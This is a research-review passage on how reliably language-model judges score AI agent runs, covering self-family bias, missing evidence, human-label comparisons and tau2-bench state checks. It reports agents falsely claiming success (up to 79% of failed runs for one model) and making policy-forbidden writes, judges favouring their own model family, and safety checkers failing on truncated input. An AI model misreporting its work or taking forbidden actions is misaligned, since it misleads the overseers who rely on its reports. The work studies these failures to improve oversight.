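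Several measurements suggest that judges favor agents from their own model family. In *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026), a study of complaint handling, each of four judges gave its largest relative advantage to agents from its own family. Podivilov and colleagues had GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge the same coding runs, which those two models had produced. Each judge preferred its own family's agent in 18% of the comparisons, and each preferred the other's in 5%. Differences in quality can't explain why the judges disagreed, because both read the same runs.

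The judges disagreed most on the criteria that depend most on taste. When they rated how pleasant the agent was to work with, there were 11 cases where both judges preferred their own model's agent and none where both preferred the other's. For the end result, the counts were seven and three, which is weak evidence of bias about whether the agent did its job. Both judges agreed that the GPT-5.5 agent was better on average.

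Numerical scores can shift without much change in the ranking. *GAUGE* compared scores from Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 for customer-service agents. On a seven-point scale, Opus's score minus GPT-5.5's was 0.75 points higher for Claude agents than for other agents. Both judges still ranked the 25 agents in much the same order as the benchmark's own checks did. A difference of that size matters more if a company approves any agent that scores above a fixed threshold than if it only compares rankings.

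Hiding the names of the models doesn't remove the effect. Brueckner, Patel and colleagues (2026) concealed which model had produced each run in *K-Bench*, a benchmark of scientific requests from real users. After a calibration adjustment, the judge gpt-5.6-sol still rated its own runs 0.83 points higher on a ten-point scale, and it ranked a sibling model two places higher than the other judges did. No person scored the runs, so it isn't certain that the other judges were right.

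The simplest protection against family bias is to use a judge from a family that isn't competing. *CoEval* (2026) never lets a judge score its own family. Correcting for the remaining family bias moved scores by at most 0.016 and changed no rankings. This rule doesn't prevent errors that judges from different families share. In *GAUGE*, averaging the scores of two Claude judges and two GPT judges still put the worse agent ahead in 27 of 87 close pairs, as many as the best single judge. The error rate fell to about 15% only when the evaluators declined to rank pairs whose scores differed by no more than the judge's sampling noise.

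### What the judge gets to see

The evidence a judge sees may affect its verdict more than the choice of judge. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, gave the same judges the same instructions with and without the source material the answer was supposed to follow. In one example, a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house, and an assistant replied that the passages it had retrieved didn't say, although one of them gave a price range. A judge that couldn't see the passages found no error in three attempts, but caught the mistake once it could read them.

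Kumar and colleagues tested three judges: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, which costs 10 to 17 times as much as Gemini. On answers in which people had marked the errors, they measured F1, which combines the share of errors found with the share of complaints that are correct. The strongest judge scored 0.217 without the source, while a mid-tier judge with the source scored 0.336.

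A second test used 1,100 claims that people had labelled as supported or unsupported by a document. It scored judges by balanced accuracy, the average of their success rates on supported and unsupported claims, where guessing scores 0.5. The best judge without the document scored 0.587 and the worst judge with it scored 0.775, so using a more expensive judge did not make up for the missing document.

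Judges without the source often flagged correct content as wrong. On sentences from news summaries, a judge without the article flagged 93% of the erroneous sentences but also 80% of the correct ones. With the article, it flagged 31% of the correct ones. Acting on such a judge's criticism can make answers worse. When two small models revised their answers using criticism from a judge that hadn't seen the instructions, the share of requirements they met fell from 84% to 70%. Telling them only to revise raised it to 87%.

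Extra context can make a judge less accurate. Giving it a source from the wrong item raised false alarms from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer. When Kumar and colleagues placed a correct reference summary beside the article, balanced accuracy fell from 0.769 to 0.618. They attribute the drop to the judge treating the reference as the only acceptable summary and objecting to true sentences that it didn't contain. A reference did help for questions with a single right answer.

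Kumar and colleagues also tested 81 predictions derived from a theory of regulation, and only 32 met the thresholds set in advance, so the measured differences are more convincing than the theory. Those differences come from documents, not agent runs, so the exact numbers shouldn't be applied to agents. The same problem arises with agents, though, because a judge that reads only "Your refund has been issued" lacks the database record, just as the judge in the study lacked the passages. An agent's stated reasoning can also mislead a judge, swaying its verdict even when the agent's actions are unchanged.

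Sometimes software drops evidence that the evaluator meant to give the judge. In *Does the Judge See What the Evaluation Requires?*, Xia, Lu and colleagues (2026) examined a pipeline that converted 30 agent runs into text for a judge, which had to decide whether particular steps were wrong. Agents often leave the message text empty and put their action in a separate field for tool calls. The pipeline didn't copy that field, so 53 of the 60 steps under judgment were blank.

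The pipeline was meant to test whether seeing the rest of a run helps a judge recognise an earlier error. The judge, Claude Opus 5, could answer yes, no or "cannot decide", and a step counted as flagged only if it answered yes twice. When it saw the run only up to a blank step, it always answered "cannot decide" at least once, and the pipeline counted the step as not flagged. Xia and colleagues then restored the missing calls and repeated the test on 30 erroneous and 30 correct steps.

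| Steps flagged as wrong | Run up to the step | Whole run |
|---|---|---|
| Erroneous steps, calls missing | 2 of 30 | 17 of 30 |
| Erroneous steps, calls restored | 20 of 30 | 22 of 30 |
| Correct steps, calls missing | 0 of 30 | 2 of 30 |
| Correct steps, calls restored | 2 of 30 | 2 of 30 |

Most of the apparent benefit of later context came from faulty input that left out the calls. With the calls missing, later context added 15 flags on erroneous steps and two on correct ones. With the calls restored, it added two flags on erroneous steps and none on correct ones.

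The judges' answers did not reliably reveal this fault. Other judges often gave a verdict on the blank steps instead of abstaining. GPT-5.6-luna flagged 20 of the 26 blank steps that were erroneous and 22 of the 27 that were correct. The pipeline's checks also missed the fault. A matching hash (a digital fingerprint of a file) showed only that the text hadn't changed since the software produced it, and the text was already incomplete by then.

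Xia and colleagues propose four tests of what they call input assurance, meaning evidence that the judge receives what the evaluation requires. None of them needs a live judge:

1. Convert a message whose only action is in the tool-call field, and compare the result with the original record.
2. Break each requirement on purpose and see whether the checking software notices. Two separately written checkers both accepted a tool result that belonged to no call.
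3. Make a check fail, then try to continue. No output from the failed attempt should reach the judge.
4. Alter a file after it has passed its checks. The pipeline should refuse to use it.

Added safeguards stopped 18 of 19 deliberately constructed faults, and the remaining one involved a leftover script that never ran. The case covers a single pipeline, chosen because it had already gone wrong, so it doesn't show how common such faults are. The first test takes little enough effort to run before trusting any judge of agent runs.

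## Judges compared with human labels of agent runs

Researchers measure how often judges are wrong about ordinary agent runs by asking people to label the same runs. Lù and colleagues built the first benchmark of this kind for web agents. They collected 1,302 runs by four agents on five sets of tasks, from shopping on a mock website to updating records in office software. Six experts on web agents labelled the runs using the screenshots, the actions and the agent's stated reasoning, and could open the website when the screenshots weren't enough to decide.

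Lù and colleagues then compared 12 judges and the benchmarks' own scoring rules with the expert labels.

| Scoring method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Judge with GPT-4o (most precise) | 69.8% | 83.1% |
| Judge with Qwen2.5-VL (highest recall) | 64.3% | 89.8% |
| Judge from the earlier NNetNav project (least precise) | 52.5% | 82.4% |
| The benchmarks' own rules | 83.8% | 55.9% |

Even the most precise judge was wrong about 30% or so of the runs it passed, according to the experts. The rules made this mistake less often but missed 44% of the successes. For example, one task asked for the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. The agent answered in a full sentence that it was Acadia National Park, and the rule failed the run because it accepted only the park's name.

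These errors affected the ranking of the agents. The WebArena tasks gave these success rates:

| Agent | Experts | GPT-4o judge | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1% | 64.1% | 30.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 50.0% | 25.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 52.6% | 29.5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4% | 27.6% | 18.4% |

The experts gave GPT-4o a success rate nine points higher than Qwen2.5-VL's, but the judge and the rules both ranked Qwen2.5-VL higher. The judge overstated Qwen2.5-VL's success rate by 19 points and GPT-4o's by 8, so applying the same correction to both agents would not fix the error. Each agent attempted fewer than 100 of these tasks, so chance may explain part of the reversal.

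Many of the judge's mistakes came from accepting the agent's false claims. In one run, a user asked for the product in the second row and second column of a page. The agent opened the second product in the first row and wrote that it was the right one, and the judge accepted this. In another run, the agent failed several times to apply a search filter and then claimed it had succeeded, and the judge repeated the claim in its reasoning. Other mistakes came from missing details. One user asked the agent to buy a box of cereal, and the judge passed a run in which the agent only added it to the cart. The judges did far worse at flagging side effects.

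### Newer models and easier runs

The judges in that study used models that are now several generations old. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) adapted the same judge design for phone agents and ran it with newer models. Their dataset has 931 runs across 59 Android apps. Two to four graduate students labelled each run and discussed any disagreements. The researchers tested six judge methods with five models each, and the accuracy of the 30 resulting judges ranged from 76% to 91%. With Gemini 3 Flash, Lù and colleagues' design was right on 89.3% of runs and had a precision of 88.6%.

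Much of the rise in precision from 70% to 89% reflects a difference in how often the agents succeeded rather than better judging. Experts passed about 27% of the web runs, while annotators passed 53% of the phone runs.

Qwen2.5-VL was a judge in both studies, so its results show the effect of the success rate without a change of model. Its precision was 64% on the web runs and 80% on the phone runs. Its false-pass rate, calculated from precision, recall and the share of successes, was roughly 19% on the web runs and 27% on the phone runs. It was more likely to pass a failed phone run than a failed web run, even though its passes were more often correct on the phone runs. Gemini 3 Flash had a false-pass rate of about 13% on the phone runs, close to the estimate for GPT-4o on the web runs. If only 27% of the phone runs had succeeded, Gemini's precision would have been about 72%.

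Gemini did recognise more of the successes, 92% compared with GPT-4o's 83%. The tasks were different, so we can't tell from these two studies how much judges have improved.

The best judges of phone-agent runs were good enough to rank agents that differed widely. Wang and colleagues split the runs into 24 combinations of agent and benchmark, with success rates from 14% to 89%. The most accurate judge ordered the combinations almost exactly as the annotators did, with a rank correlation of 0.97. Each of the 30 judges misestimated a combination's success rate by an average of 4 to 17 percentage points, depending on the judge. How well a judge ranked the agents was strongly related to its overall accuracy but unrelated to its precision. A judge that passes few runs can have high precision and still miss many of some agents' successes.

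### What the judge sees and how strict it is

The most accurate judge of phone tasks was one of the simplest. It read the task, the list of actions and up to 48 screenshots evenly spaced through the run. With GPT-5-mini, it used about 3,500 tokens (the word fragments that models process) per run. A more elaborate method used about 22,000 and was no more accurate.

Judges were more accurate when given screenshots from throughout the run. GPT-5-mini was right on 83.8% of runs when given only the last screenshot and 90.8% when given up to 48. Three other models improved by roughly two to five points. More images don't always help. When Wang and colleagues kept the total number of pixels constant, accuracy was four points lower with 192 tiny screenshots than with 48 larger ones. Lù and colleagues also found that adding a text outline of the page to the last screenshot made a GPT-4o mini judge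 slightly less precise.

To see what judges still get wrong, Wang and colleagues looked for runs on which at least four of the five methods from earlier benchmarks gave the wrong verdict. They sorted the errors into seven categories:

| Category | What happens | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Last-frame anchoring | The agent creates the requested folder and then opens another screen, and the judge relies on the last screenshot | False fail |
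| Unfamiliar success state | The task is to "start chatting", and the judge expects a sent message when an open conversation is enough | False fail |
| Invisible state change | The agent completes the task, but the change doesn't appear on the screen | False fail |
| Verification gap | No screenshot confirms an irreversible action such as a deletion, although the final state fits it | False fail |
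| Surface match | The final screen resembles the right one, and the judge doesn't check the actual answer | False pass |
| Partial completion | The agent does only part of the task | False pass |
| Constraint violation | The agent ignores a condition such as "nearest" or "cheapest" | False pass |

GPT-5-mini and Qwen2.5-VL tended to err in opposite directions. Most methods using GPT-5-mini misjudged the same 48 runs, of which 30 were false fails, and the most common cause was last-frame anchoring. Most methods using Qwen2.5-VL misjudged 78 runs, of which 71 were false passes, mostly on runs that completed only part of the task or violated a constraint. Only 22 runs were in both groups, so many of these errors depended more on the model than on the run.

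Evaluators can also choose how strict to be. When Wang and colleagues ran all six methods with GPT-5-mini and counted a run as successful if at least three methods passed it, precision was 90% and recall was 93%. Requiring at least five methods to pass it raised precision to 95% but lowered recall to 67%. The stricter setting suits an evaluator who needs to trust each pass, but it would badly understate an agent's success rate.

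### Judging one criterion at a time

A judge that reads a whole run and gives one verdict has to work out what the task requires, find the evidence and weigh it, all in one response. Rosset and colleagues separate these jobs in their Universal Verifier, which scores agents that operate websites:

1. A model writes a rubric from the task alone, before seeing the run. The criteria shouldn't overlap, so that one mistake doesn't cost points several times. Some are conditional, such as buying ordinary blueberries only if organic ones are unavailable.
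2. A model rates how relevant each screenshot is to each criterion. The verifier keeps the few most relevant ones for every criterion, so evidence from early in a long run isn't lost.
3. A model extracts the evidence from those screenshots and works out which conditional criteria apply.
4. The verifier scores the rubric once from the agent's text and actions, and again with the screenshots. A difference between the two can reveal a claim that the agent made up.
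5. A separate pass looks for side effects, such as a product in the cart when the user only asked to compare shipping costs.
6. The process score is the number of points earned divided by the points available on the criteria that apply. A separate step decides the outcome, pass or fail.

This takes many more model calls than a single verdict. A typical run with 47 screenshots and three criteria needed 65 calls. But the verifier can catch small errors this way. For example, one agent summarising a research paper reported a 6.2% improvement on a measure of caption quality, but the figure in the paper's abstract, visible in a screenshot, was 2.8%.

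Rosset and colleagues attribute about half of their gains in agreement with people to better rubrics. Early rubrics contained requirements nobody had asked for. For a task to find a concert and then look up songs by its performers, the rubric deducted points for missing ticket prices and web links. When the same model call wrote and scored the rubric, it also tended to choose criteria that matched what the agent had done.

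The researchers tested the verifier on CUAVerifierBench, a dataset of 246 human-labelled runs by a small web agent called Fara-7B. Their own experts labelled 140 runs, and annotators from an outside company, Browserbase, labelled the other 106. For comparison, the researchers also tested two earlier judges. WebVoyager's judge reads the screenshots and the agent's final answer, and WebJudge reads the actions and a selection of screenshots.

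| Judge and model | Kappa, 140 / 106 runs | False-pass rate | False-fail rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager, GPT-4o | 0.31 / 0.13 | 45% / 60% | 24% / 12% |
| WebVoyager, GPT-5.2 | 0.43 / 0.36 | 10% / 28% | 44% / 18% |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 0.44 / 0.26 | 22% / 40% | 33% / 12% |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 0.33 / 0.31 | 7% / 26% | 57% / 29% |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 0.64 / 0.58 | 1% / 8% | 32% / 31% |

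A newer model mainly made the older judges stricter. On the 140 runs, replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5.2 in WebVoyager's judge cut false passes from 45% to 10% but raised false fails from 24% to 44%. WebJudge's agreement with people fell on these runs. The Universal Verifier did much better with the same GPT-5.2, which is good evidence that its design matters. But Rosset and colleagues developed it by repeatedly checking its agreement with labels on the 140 runs, so its agreement score of 0.64 is probably somewhat inflated.

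The Universal Verifier almost never passed a failed run, but it rejected nearly a third of the successful ones. Its passes are therefore much more reliable than its estimates of an agent's success rate. On WebVoyager's tasks, the benchmark's GPT-4o judge gave Fara-7B a success rate of 74.6%, while the Universal Verifier gave 37.9%. Given the error rates of the two systems, the true rate probably lies between these figures.

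Agreement is highest when people and judges decide on narrow criteria. *SkillForgeBench* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 842 professional tasks. Human experts revised each rubric into single requirements with explicit conditions for passing. The judge, GPT-5.5 running as an agent, could inspect the final files as well as the transcript. *AJ-Bench* (2026) tests judges that can also query the environment with tools. On 941 decisions from 50 SkillForgeBench tasks, GPT-5.5 agreed with human judgments about 96% of the time, with a kappa of about 0.90. Two runs of the judge disagreed with each other about as often as either disagreed with the human judgments.

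Each of these decisions concerns one requirement, so the 96% isn't comparable with accuracy on whole runs. The benchmark's strict score passes a task only if every criterion passes, so a single wrong decision can change the result. The 941 decisions average about six per checklist. If disagreements occurred independently at 3.6% per decision, about a fifth of the checklists would contain at least one. The strict totals were still close. With written guidance for the task, Opus 4.8 completed 52% and 56% of tasks according to the two judge runs, and 54% according to the human judgments.

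Strict completion rates fell sharply when Li and colleagues replaced GPT-5.5 with Sonnet 5.5 as the judge of the same runs. Opus 4.8's rate fell from 52% to 30%, although the average share of criteria it met fell only from 82% to 78%. The ranking of the three agents tested this way didn't change. An evaluator could therefore use either judge to rank these agents, but the absolute completion rate depends heavily on the judge.

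### Harder tasks and missing answers

Judges also do worse on harder tasks. In the study by Lù and colleagues, the GPT-4o judge's precision was 95% on basic office tasks and 63% on longer ones that combined several steps. Agents also succeeded less often on the longer tasks, which would account for part of the drop in precision.

Verma, Saha and colleagues (2026) studied difficulty under more controlled conditions in *AgentJudgeBench*. They wrote 3,808 workplace requests in three versions, each vaguer than the last. Five models planned the tool calls for each request, but nobody executed the plans. Six judges then scored every plan for its choice of tools, arguments, call order and how much of the request it covered. The reference was a program that compared each plan with a stored correct sequence. Agreement was 100% minus the average distance between the judge's score and the program's,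 so a judge got partial credit for coming close.

Verma and colleagues report that all six judges reached 77% to 82% agreement on hard requests when they couldn't see the stored answer. Agreement fell outside this range for some of the models that wrote the plans, averaging 71% for the weakest model and 84% for Llama 3.3 70B. The judges ranged from a small open model to the strongest commercial ones, but they were within about four points of each other on plans by any one model, so using a larger judge gained little.

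The prompt caused part of this ceiling by telling judges to give full marks by default. When Verma and colleagues changed the default to half marks, agreement rose by four to six points for plans by the two weakest models and by at most one point for the others. The reference may account for some of the rest, because the stored answer stayed the same as the requests became vaguer. A plan could therefore follow a reasonable reading of a vague request and still count as wrong. One annotator checked the program's scores on 120 hard requests and agreed with 92.7% of them overall, but with only 82.5% of the scores for arguments, because the program penalised valid optional arguments.

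Showing judges the correct answer helped some of them but lowered average agreement by 3.9 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1.5 for GPT-5.4. Both tended to mark down plans that put the calls in a different but equally valid order. On the harder requests, Gemini's agreement was just as low when the answer it was shown came from an unrelated task, which suggests that it responded more to the presence of an answer than to its content.

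More detailed instructions had mixed effects too. Asking for a separate score on each of the four aspects raised agreement by about five to six points for one pairing of judge and planning model, but for another it raised agreement on easier requests and slightly lowered it on hard ones. Letting a judge reason at length before answering changed agreement by at most 0.3 points.

### How reliable the human labels are

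All of these comparisons depend on uncertain human labels. Lù and colleagues had a second annotator label one agent's WebArena runs, and the two annotators agreed 89.3% of the time. For the phone runs, pairs of annotators agreed 88.4% of the time. The best phone judge matched the final labels 91% of the time, about as often as two annotators agreed with each other. The final labels should be better than one person's, though, because the annotators discussed their disagreements.

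Two people can also agree on a wrong label. Rosset and colleagues had an expert review 30 of the web runs that Lù and colleagues' annotators had labelled as successes, all of them runs that the agent had ended itself. The expert, who applied Rosset and colleagues' own definition of success, rejected 8 of them, or 27%. In one, the agent was supposed to open the item pictured with a screenshot of a desktop computer but opened one with a screenshot from a phone. With only 30 runs, the true share of disputed successes could plausibly be from 12% to 46%.

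If the expert was right, the benchmarks' rules may be more accurate than they appeared. If 27% of all the labelled successes were really failures, and the rules had correctly rejected all of them, the rules' recall would be about 76% instead of 56%. The judges' precision could only fall, because some runs counted as correct passes would become false passes.

Annotators also changed some of their labels after seeing a verifier's reasoning. The Browserbase annotators first labelled the 106 runs while able to see the Universal Verifier's rubric but not its scores. After seeing its verdict and explanation, they changed 34 outcome labels, about 17% of the total. Of these, 31 went from success to failure, in agreement with the verifier. The published error rates imply that the share of runs counted as successes fell from roughly 28% to 16%.

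The kappa of 0.58 in the table compares the verifier with labels that annotators revised after reading its reasoning. With the original labels, kappa was 0.39 and the verifier failed 62% of the runs that people had passed. The annotators' original labels agreed with each other more closely, with a kappa of 0.57. Rosset and colleagues say their verifier agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other, but for outcomes this holds only with the revised labels.

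Some of the revisions clearly corrected mistakes. One task asked for the cheapest certified used Porsche 911 that met several conditions. An annotator passed the run because the agent had set the right filters. After reading the verifier's explanation, the annotator noticed that the results showed a cheaper car. Other revisions depended more on what counts as success. The same annotator had accepted a plausible list of services for a parcel pickup point. The list may have been true, but no screenshot gave the agent evidence that the location offered those services.

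Annotators may also have deferred to a confident explanation. The experiment can't distinguish deference from real correction, because nobody showed them deliberately wrong verdicts to see whether they would accept those too. To measure a verifier, evaluators should therefore use the labels people gave before seeing its verdict, and have someone else settle the disputed runs from the original evidence.

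## The same runs scored by a judge and by a state check

The tau2-bench benchmark stores a correct final database for every task, so researchers can score the same runs with a judge and with a state check, and ask people to settle any disagreements. Im and Advani both used the benchmark to compare judges with the state check.

### How tau2-bench scores a run

*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) sets up a conversation between two language models. One is the agent under test, which has a policy document, a database and about a dozen tools. Roughly half of the tools change the database, and the rest only read it. The other model plays the customer and follows a short script. The airline domain has 50 tasks and a database of 300 flights and 2,000 reservations, and the retail domain has 115 tasks and 1,000 orders. In the third domain, telecom, the customer also has tools, such as one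 that switches a simulated phone out of airplane mode.

Each task specifies which checks decide success. Some airline and retail tasks require the agent both to tell the customer a particular fact and to leave the database in the correct state. Many of the tasks tempt the agent to make a change the policy forbids.

Im follows one such task through several ways of scoring. A customer asks an airline agent to cancel a reservation. The policy doesn't allow it, so the agent should refuse, but it calls the cancellation tool and the database records the change. The benchmark fails the run because the final database differs from the gold one. The judge reads a conversation that ends politely with the customer getting what they asked for, and passes the run.

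Im also scored the run with a simple rule that involves no model. The rule compares whether the task called for a write (a change to the database) with whether one happened. The cancellation task called for no write but one happened, so the rule fails the run and labels it a "premature commitment", meaning a forbidden write. It also fails runs in which a write was due but none happened, which would include the kettle run. The rule ignores what the agent wrote, so it would pass an agent that refunded $400 for the $40 kettle.

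### How often the two disagree

Im ran 90 tasks, 50 from airline and 40 from retail, with GPT-4.1 and the smaller GPT-4.1-mini as agents. Each agent attempted every task three times under each of four arrangements of safeguards, for a total of 2,160 runs. The main judge, GPT-4.1-mini, read the transcript and tool calls twice, without the policy or the gold annotation. If the two readings disagreed, the verdict counted as a pass.

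This judge repeated its own verdict on 98.2% of runs but agreed with the benchmark on only 56.2%. Nearly all the disagreements were runs that the judge passed and the benchmark failed. There were 929 of these, or 92.3% of the 1,007 runs that the benchmark failed. The judge failed only 17 of the runs that the benchmark passed.

These counts imply that the judge passed about 96% of all runs. A judge that passed everything would have agreed with the benchmark 53.4% of the time, so reading the transcripts raised agreement by less than three percentage points. Kappa is about 0.07 and Youden's J is about 0.06. At that J, correcting the judge's pass rate would multiply any sampling error by about 16.

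Agreement ranged from 48.8% for the smaller agent on airline tasks to 68.3% for the larger one on retail tasks. This difference is probably weak evidence about the judge's skill in either domain, because a judge that passes nearly every run agrees with the benchmark about as often as the agent succeeds.

The benchmark can also be wrong. In 13% of the airline conversations and 12% of the retail conversations that Barres and colleagues had people review, the simulated customer made a mistake that prevented the agent from completing the task. The state check fails such a run even if the agent did everything it could.

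Gold annotations contain mistakes too. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) found errors or ambiguities in 25 of the 50 airline tasks in the original tau-bench. In several of these, the gold answer cancelled a flight that the policy barred the agent from cancelling, so an agent that rightly refused would fail. *SENTINEL* (2026) replayed 2,572 failed runs from a newer banking domain and found tasks that no correct agent could pass.

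In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026) had experts review 112 tau2-bench runs. The experts disagreed with 11 of the benchmark's verdicts, of which eight were false fails and three were false passes. In one false fail, a customer who was cancelling two reservations asked what the other upcoming flights cost. The agent correctly answered $708, but the check looked for $1,628, which included reservations the customer was cancelling. Sierra, the company behind the benchmark, says in *τ³-Bench* that it has since corrected errors in the expected actions for the airline, retail and telecom tasks.

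### What people made of 120 of the runs

To find out how many of the disagreements were the judge's fault, Im chose the 120 runs for human labelling from across the domains, safeguards and patterns of disagreement, and weighted the results to represent all 2,160 runs. The two annotators answered three separate questions about each run. They could read the policy but not the gold annotation or any automatic verdict. They labelled the runs independently, then discussed and settled the 80 of 360 labels on which they differed.

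| Agreement with the final human labels | Task correct | Policy followed | Right decision about writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark's score | 81.8% | 65.3% | 75.8% |
| Write rule | 76.6% | 59.5% | 70.8% |
| Judge | 58.4% | 67.2% | 57.5% |
| Judge with the policy document | 62.2% | 67.1% | 60.0% |
| Answering "yes" every time | 56.8% | 68.8% | 55.6% |

On task correctness, the benchmark wrongly passed 7% of all runs and wrongly failed 11%, so about 18% of its verdicts were wrong by the annotators' standard. The judge was wrong on more than 40% of runs, hardly better than answering "yes" every time. Most of the 929 disputed passes therefore look like the judge's mistakes, though a fair number are the benchmark's.

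On policy compliance, none of the methods beat answering "compliant" every time. The annotators also had trouble with this question, and their kappa of 0.306 is too low to rank the methods on it. In the end they judged only whether the end result complied, which largely leaves out agents that reach a correct database by breaking procedure.

The sample contained 11 forbidden writes. The judge passed all 11, whether or not it had the policy document, while both the benchmark and the write rule failed them.

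Im counted a run as a forbidden write if the annotators found the decision to write wrong and the task called for no write. The second condition is the rule's own test, so a perfect score was guaranteed. The rule's results on all 53 runs with a wrong decision about writing are more informative. It caught 24, while the benchmark caught 40 and the judge caught 8. In 25 of the 29 runs that the rule missed, a write was due and did happen, but the agent changed the wrong thing or acted at the wrong time. The rule also failed 6 of the 67 runs in which the decision was right.

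Eleven runs are too few to estimate precisely how often the judge passes forbidden writes. Even if the runs were independent, a judge that passed 72% of forbidden writes in the long run could plausibly pass 11 out of 11. Runs on the same task also tend to resemble each other, which makes the estimate less certain still. The 929 disputed passes are stronger evidence that this judge misses failures.

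The two annotators were Im and a colleague at the same company who had no part in designing the study. Outside annotators would have been better. But neither annotator could see which method had passed a run, and the main results held when Im used only the labels on which the two had agreed independently. That subset included 10 of the 11 forbidden writes, and the judge passed all 10.

### Larger judges and the policy document

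The main judge was a small model, and the software cut each tool result to 600 characters and removed the middle of long transcripts. Im therefore had GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4.1 and the much stronger reasoning model GPT-5.6 Sol judge the 120 labelled runs again with full transcripts.

The first two columns below give false-pass and false-fail rates calculated from Im's published figures for task correctness. A run is "fully correct" if the annotators approved it on all three questions.

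| Method | False-pass rate | False-fail rate | Forbidden writes passed (of 11) | Fully correct runs failed (of 55) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 89% | 2% | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1-mini with policy | 89% | 0% | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 77% | 9% | 9 | 4 |
| GPT-4.1 with policy | 79% | 8% | 10 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 30% | 23% | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with policy | 0% | 74% | 0 | 40 |
| Write rule | 50% | 3% | 0 | 2 |
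| Benchmark's score | 16% | 20% | 0 | 9 |

Restoring the missing text hardly changed the small judge's verdicts, so truncation wasn't the main problem. The choice of model mattered much more. GPT-5.6 Sol cut the false-pass rate to 30% and caught 34 of the 53 wrong decisions about writing, ten more than the rule did, but it also failed 11 of the 55 fully correct runs. On task correctness, it agreed with people 73.7% of the time, compared with 76.6% for the rule, and the sample is too small to tell which is better. It did significantly worse than the benchmark's score.

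When given the policy, GPT-5.6 Sol marked nearly every run as failed. It caught every forbidden write, but it also failed 40 of the 55 fully correct runs, and its agreement with people on policy compliance fell to 46%. This strictness may come partly from a difference in criteria, since the annotators had agreed to forgive missteps that the agent corrected before the end of the conversation, while a judge with a long policy document might count each one as a violation. Im tested only OpenAI's models and a single basic prompt, so a prompt that stated the annotators' criterion might do better.

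The comparison with the rule is also uneven, because the rule starts with information that the judges lack. In the cancellation task, the hard part is working out whether the policy lets this customer cancel. The gold annotation already contains the answer, so the rule needs only a line of code to spot a violation. The judges had to work out the answer from the conversation.

Im suggests that companies could specify in advance whether each type of request should lead to a database write. That would work for types that always should or never should. But whether a cancellation is allowed depends on details such as the fare and the timing, so someone would have to decide each case or write a program to do so. Where such a program exists, comparing its answer with the database takes little work and catches errors that all but one of the tested judges mostly missed.

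### A judge placed before the write

Im compared four arrangements of safeguards to test whether a judge would be more useful if it could stop a forbidden write before it happened. The first had no safeguards. In the second, GPT-4.1-mini checked each proposed write against the policy and recorded any rejections, but every write went ahead. In the third, the agent could revise a rejected write twice, after which the last version went ahead. Only the fourth could block a write, by ending the run if the checker still rejected it.

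Without safeguards, the agents made forbidden writes in 60 of 540 runs, as counted by the rule. Of these, 58 were airline runs (out of 300) and only two were retail runs (out of 240), probably because few retail tasks call for a refusal.

The full safeguards didn't significantly reduce forbidden writes for either agent in either domain. The most promising result came from the smaller agent on airline tasks. When Im paired runs of the same task with and without safeguards, 11 pairs had the forbidden write only in the run without them and four had it only in the run with them, a difference that chance could explain. Across the whole experiment, the safeguards ended only 15 runs.

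The safeguards may have harmed the larger agent's performance on retail tasks. By the rule's verdicts, 17 pairs went from right to wrong when Im added the safeguards, and four went from wrong to right. This difference, too, was not significant after Im corrected for the number of comparisons, but two of the runs show how the safeguards can cause harm.

The checker received only the last 20 messages of the conversation, each cut to 800 characters, or the last eight if the total was still too long. In one run, a customer asked for a legitimate change to an order. The cut removed the order's status, which was at character 950 of a tool result. The checker rejected the change five times, mostly because it saw no confirmation of the status, and the run ended without the change. The judge then read the polite conversation and passed the run. In the other run, the shortened input left out the step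 where the customer had proved her identity, and the agent eventually gave up on her valid request.

This resembles a fault that Xia and colleagues found in their pipeline, where missing tool calls left a judge with blank steps. About 59% of retail tool results were longer than 800 characters, compared with 28% in airline, so the checker's fault could explain why the safeguards seemed to do more harm in retail. Im didn't repair the checker and repeat the experiment, so we can't tell from the results whether a checker with complete evidence would prevent forbidden writes.

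### When the agent says it succeeded

False claims of success varied by domain and model in Advani's 9,876 tau2-bench runs, which came from the benchmark's public leaderboard and covered eight model families. They appeared in 45% of failed airline runs and 47% of failed retail runs, but only 3% of failed telecom runs. By model, the share of failed runs with a false claim ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, whose reasoning tended to contain explanations of why an action should have worked rather than checks of whether it had.

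The telecom figure may be low because customers in that domain have their own tools, so a customer can check her phone and notice that it still has no signal. Advani treats this as a hypothesis. Only one domain gives customers tools, it contained just 15 false claims, and it differs from the others in many other ways.

Advani then tested whether judges could distinguish runs with a false claim from true successes, using about 100 runs of each kind. Five judges (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini) judged the runs using five prompts, including a checklist and an instruction to go through the run turn by turn. AUROC ranged from 0.46 to 0.64, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

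Three of the judges also read the runs together with the benchmark's task specification, including the list of expected actions. This comes closest to testing whether judges do badly only because they lack gold information. The specification raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's score from 0.58 to 0.63 and GPT-4o's from 0.49 to 0.53, but did not change Llama's. At least for these models, missing information was only part of the problem. All three are well behind the current best models, and GPT-5.6 Sol's results in Im's study suggest that a newer model might make better use of the list.

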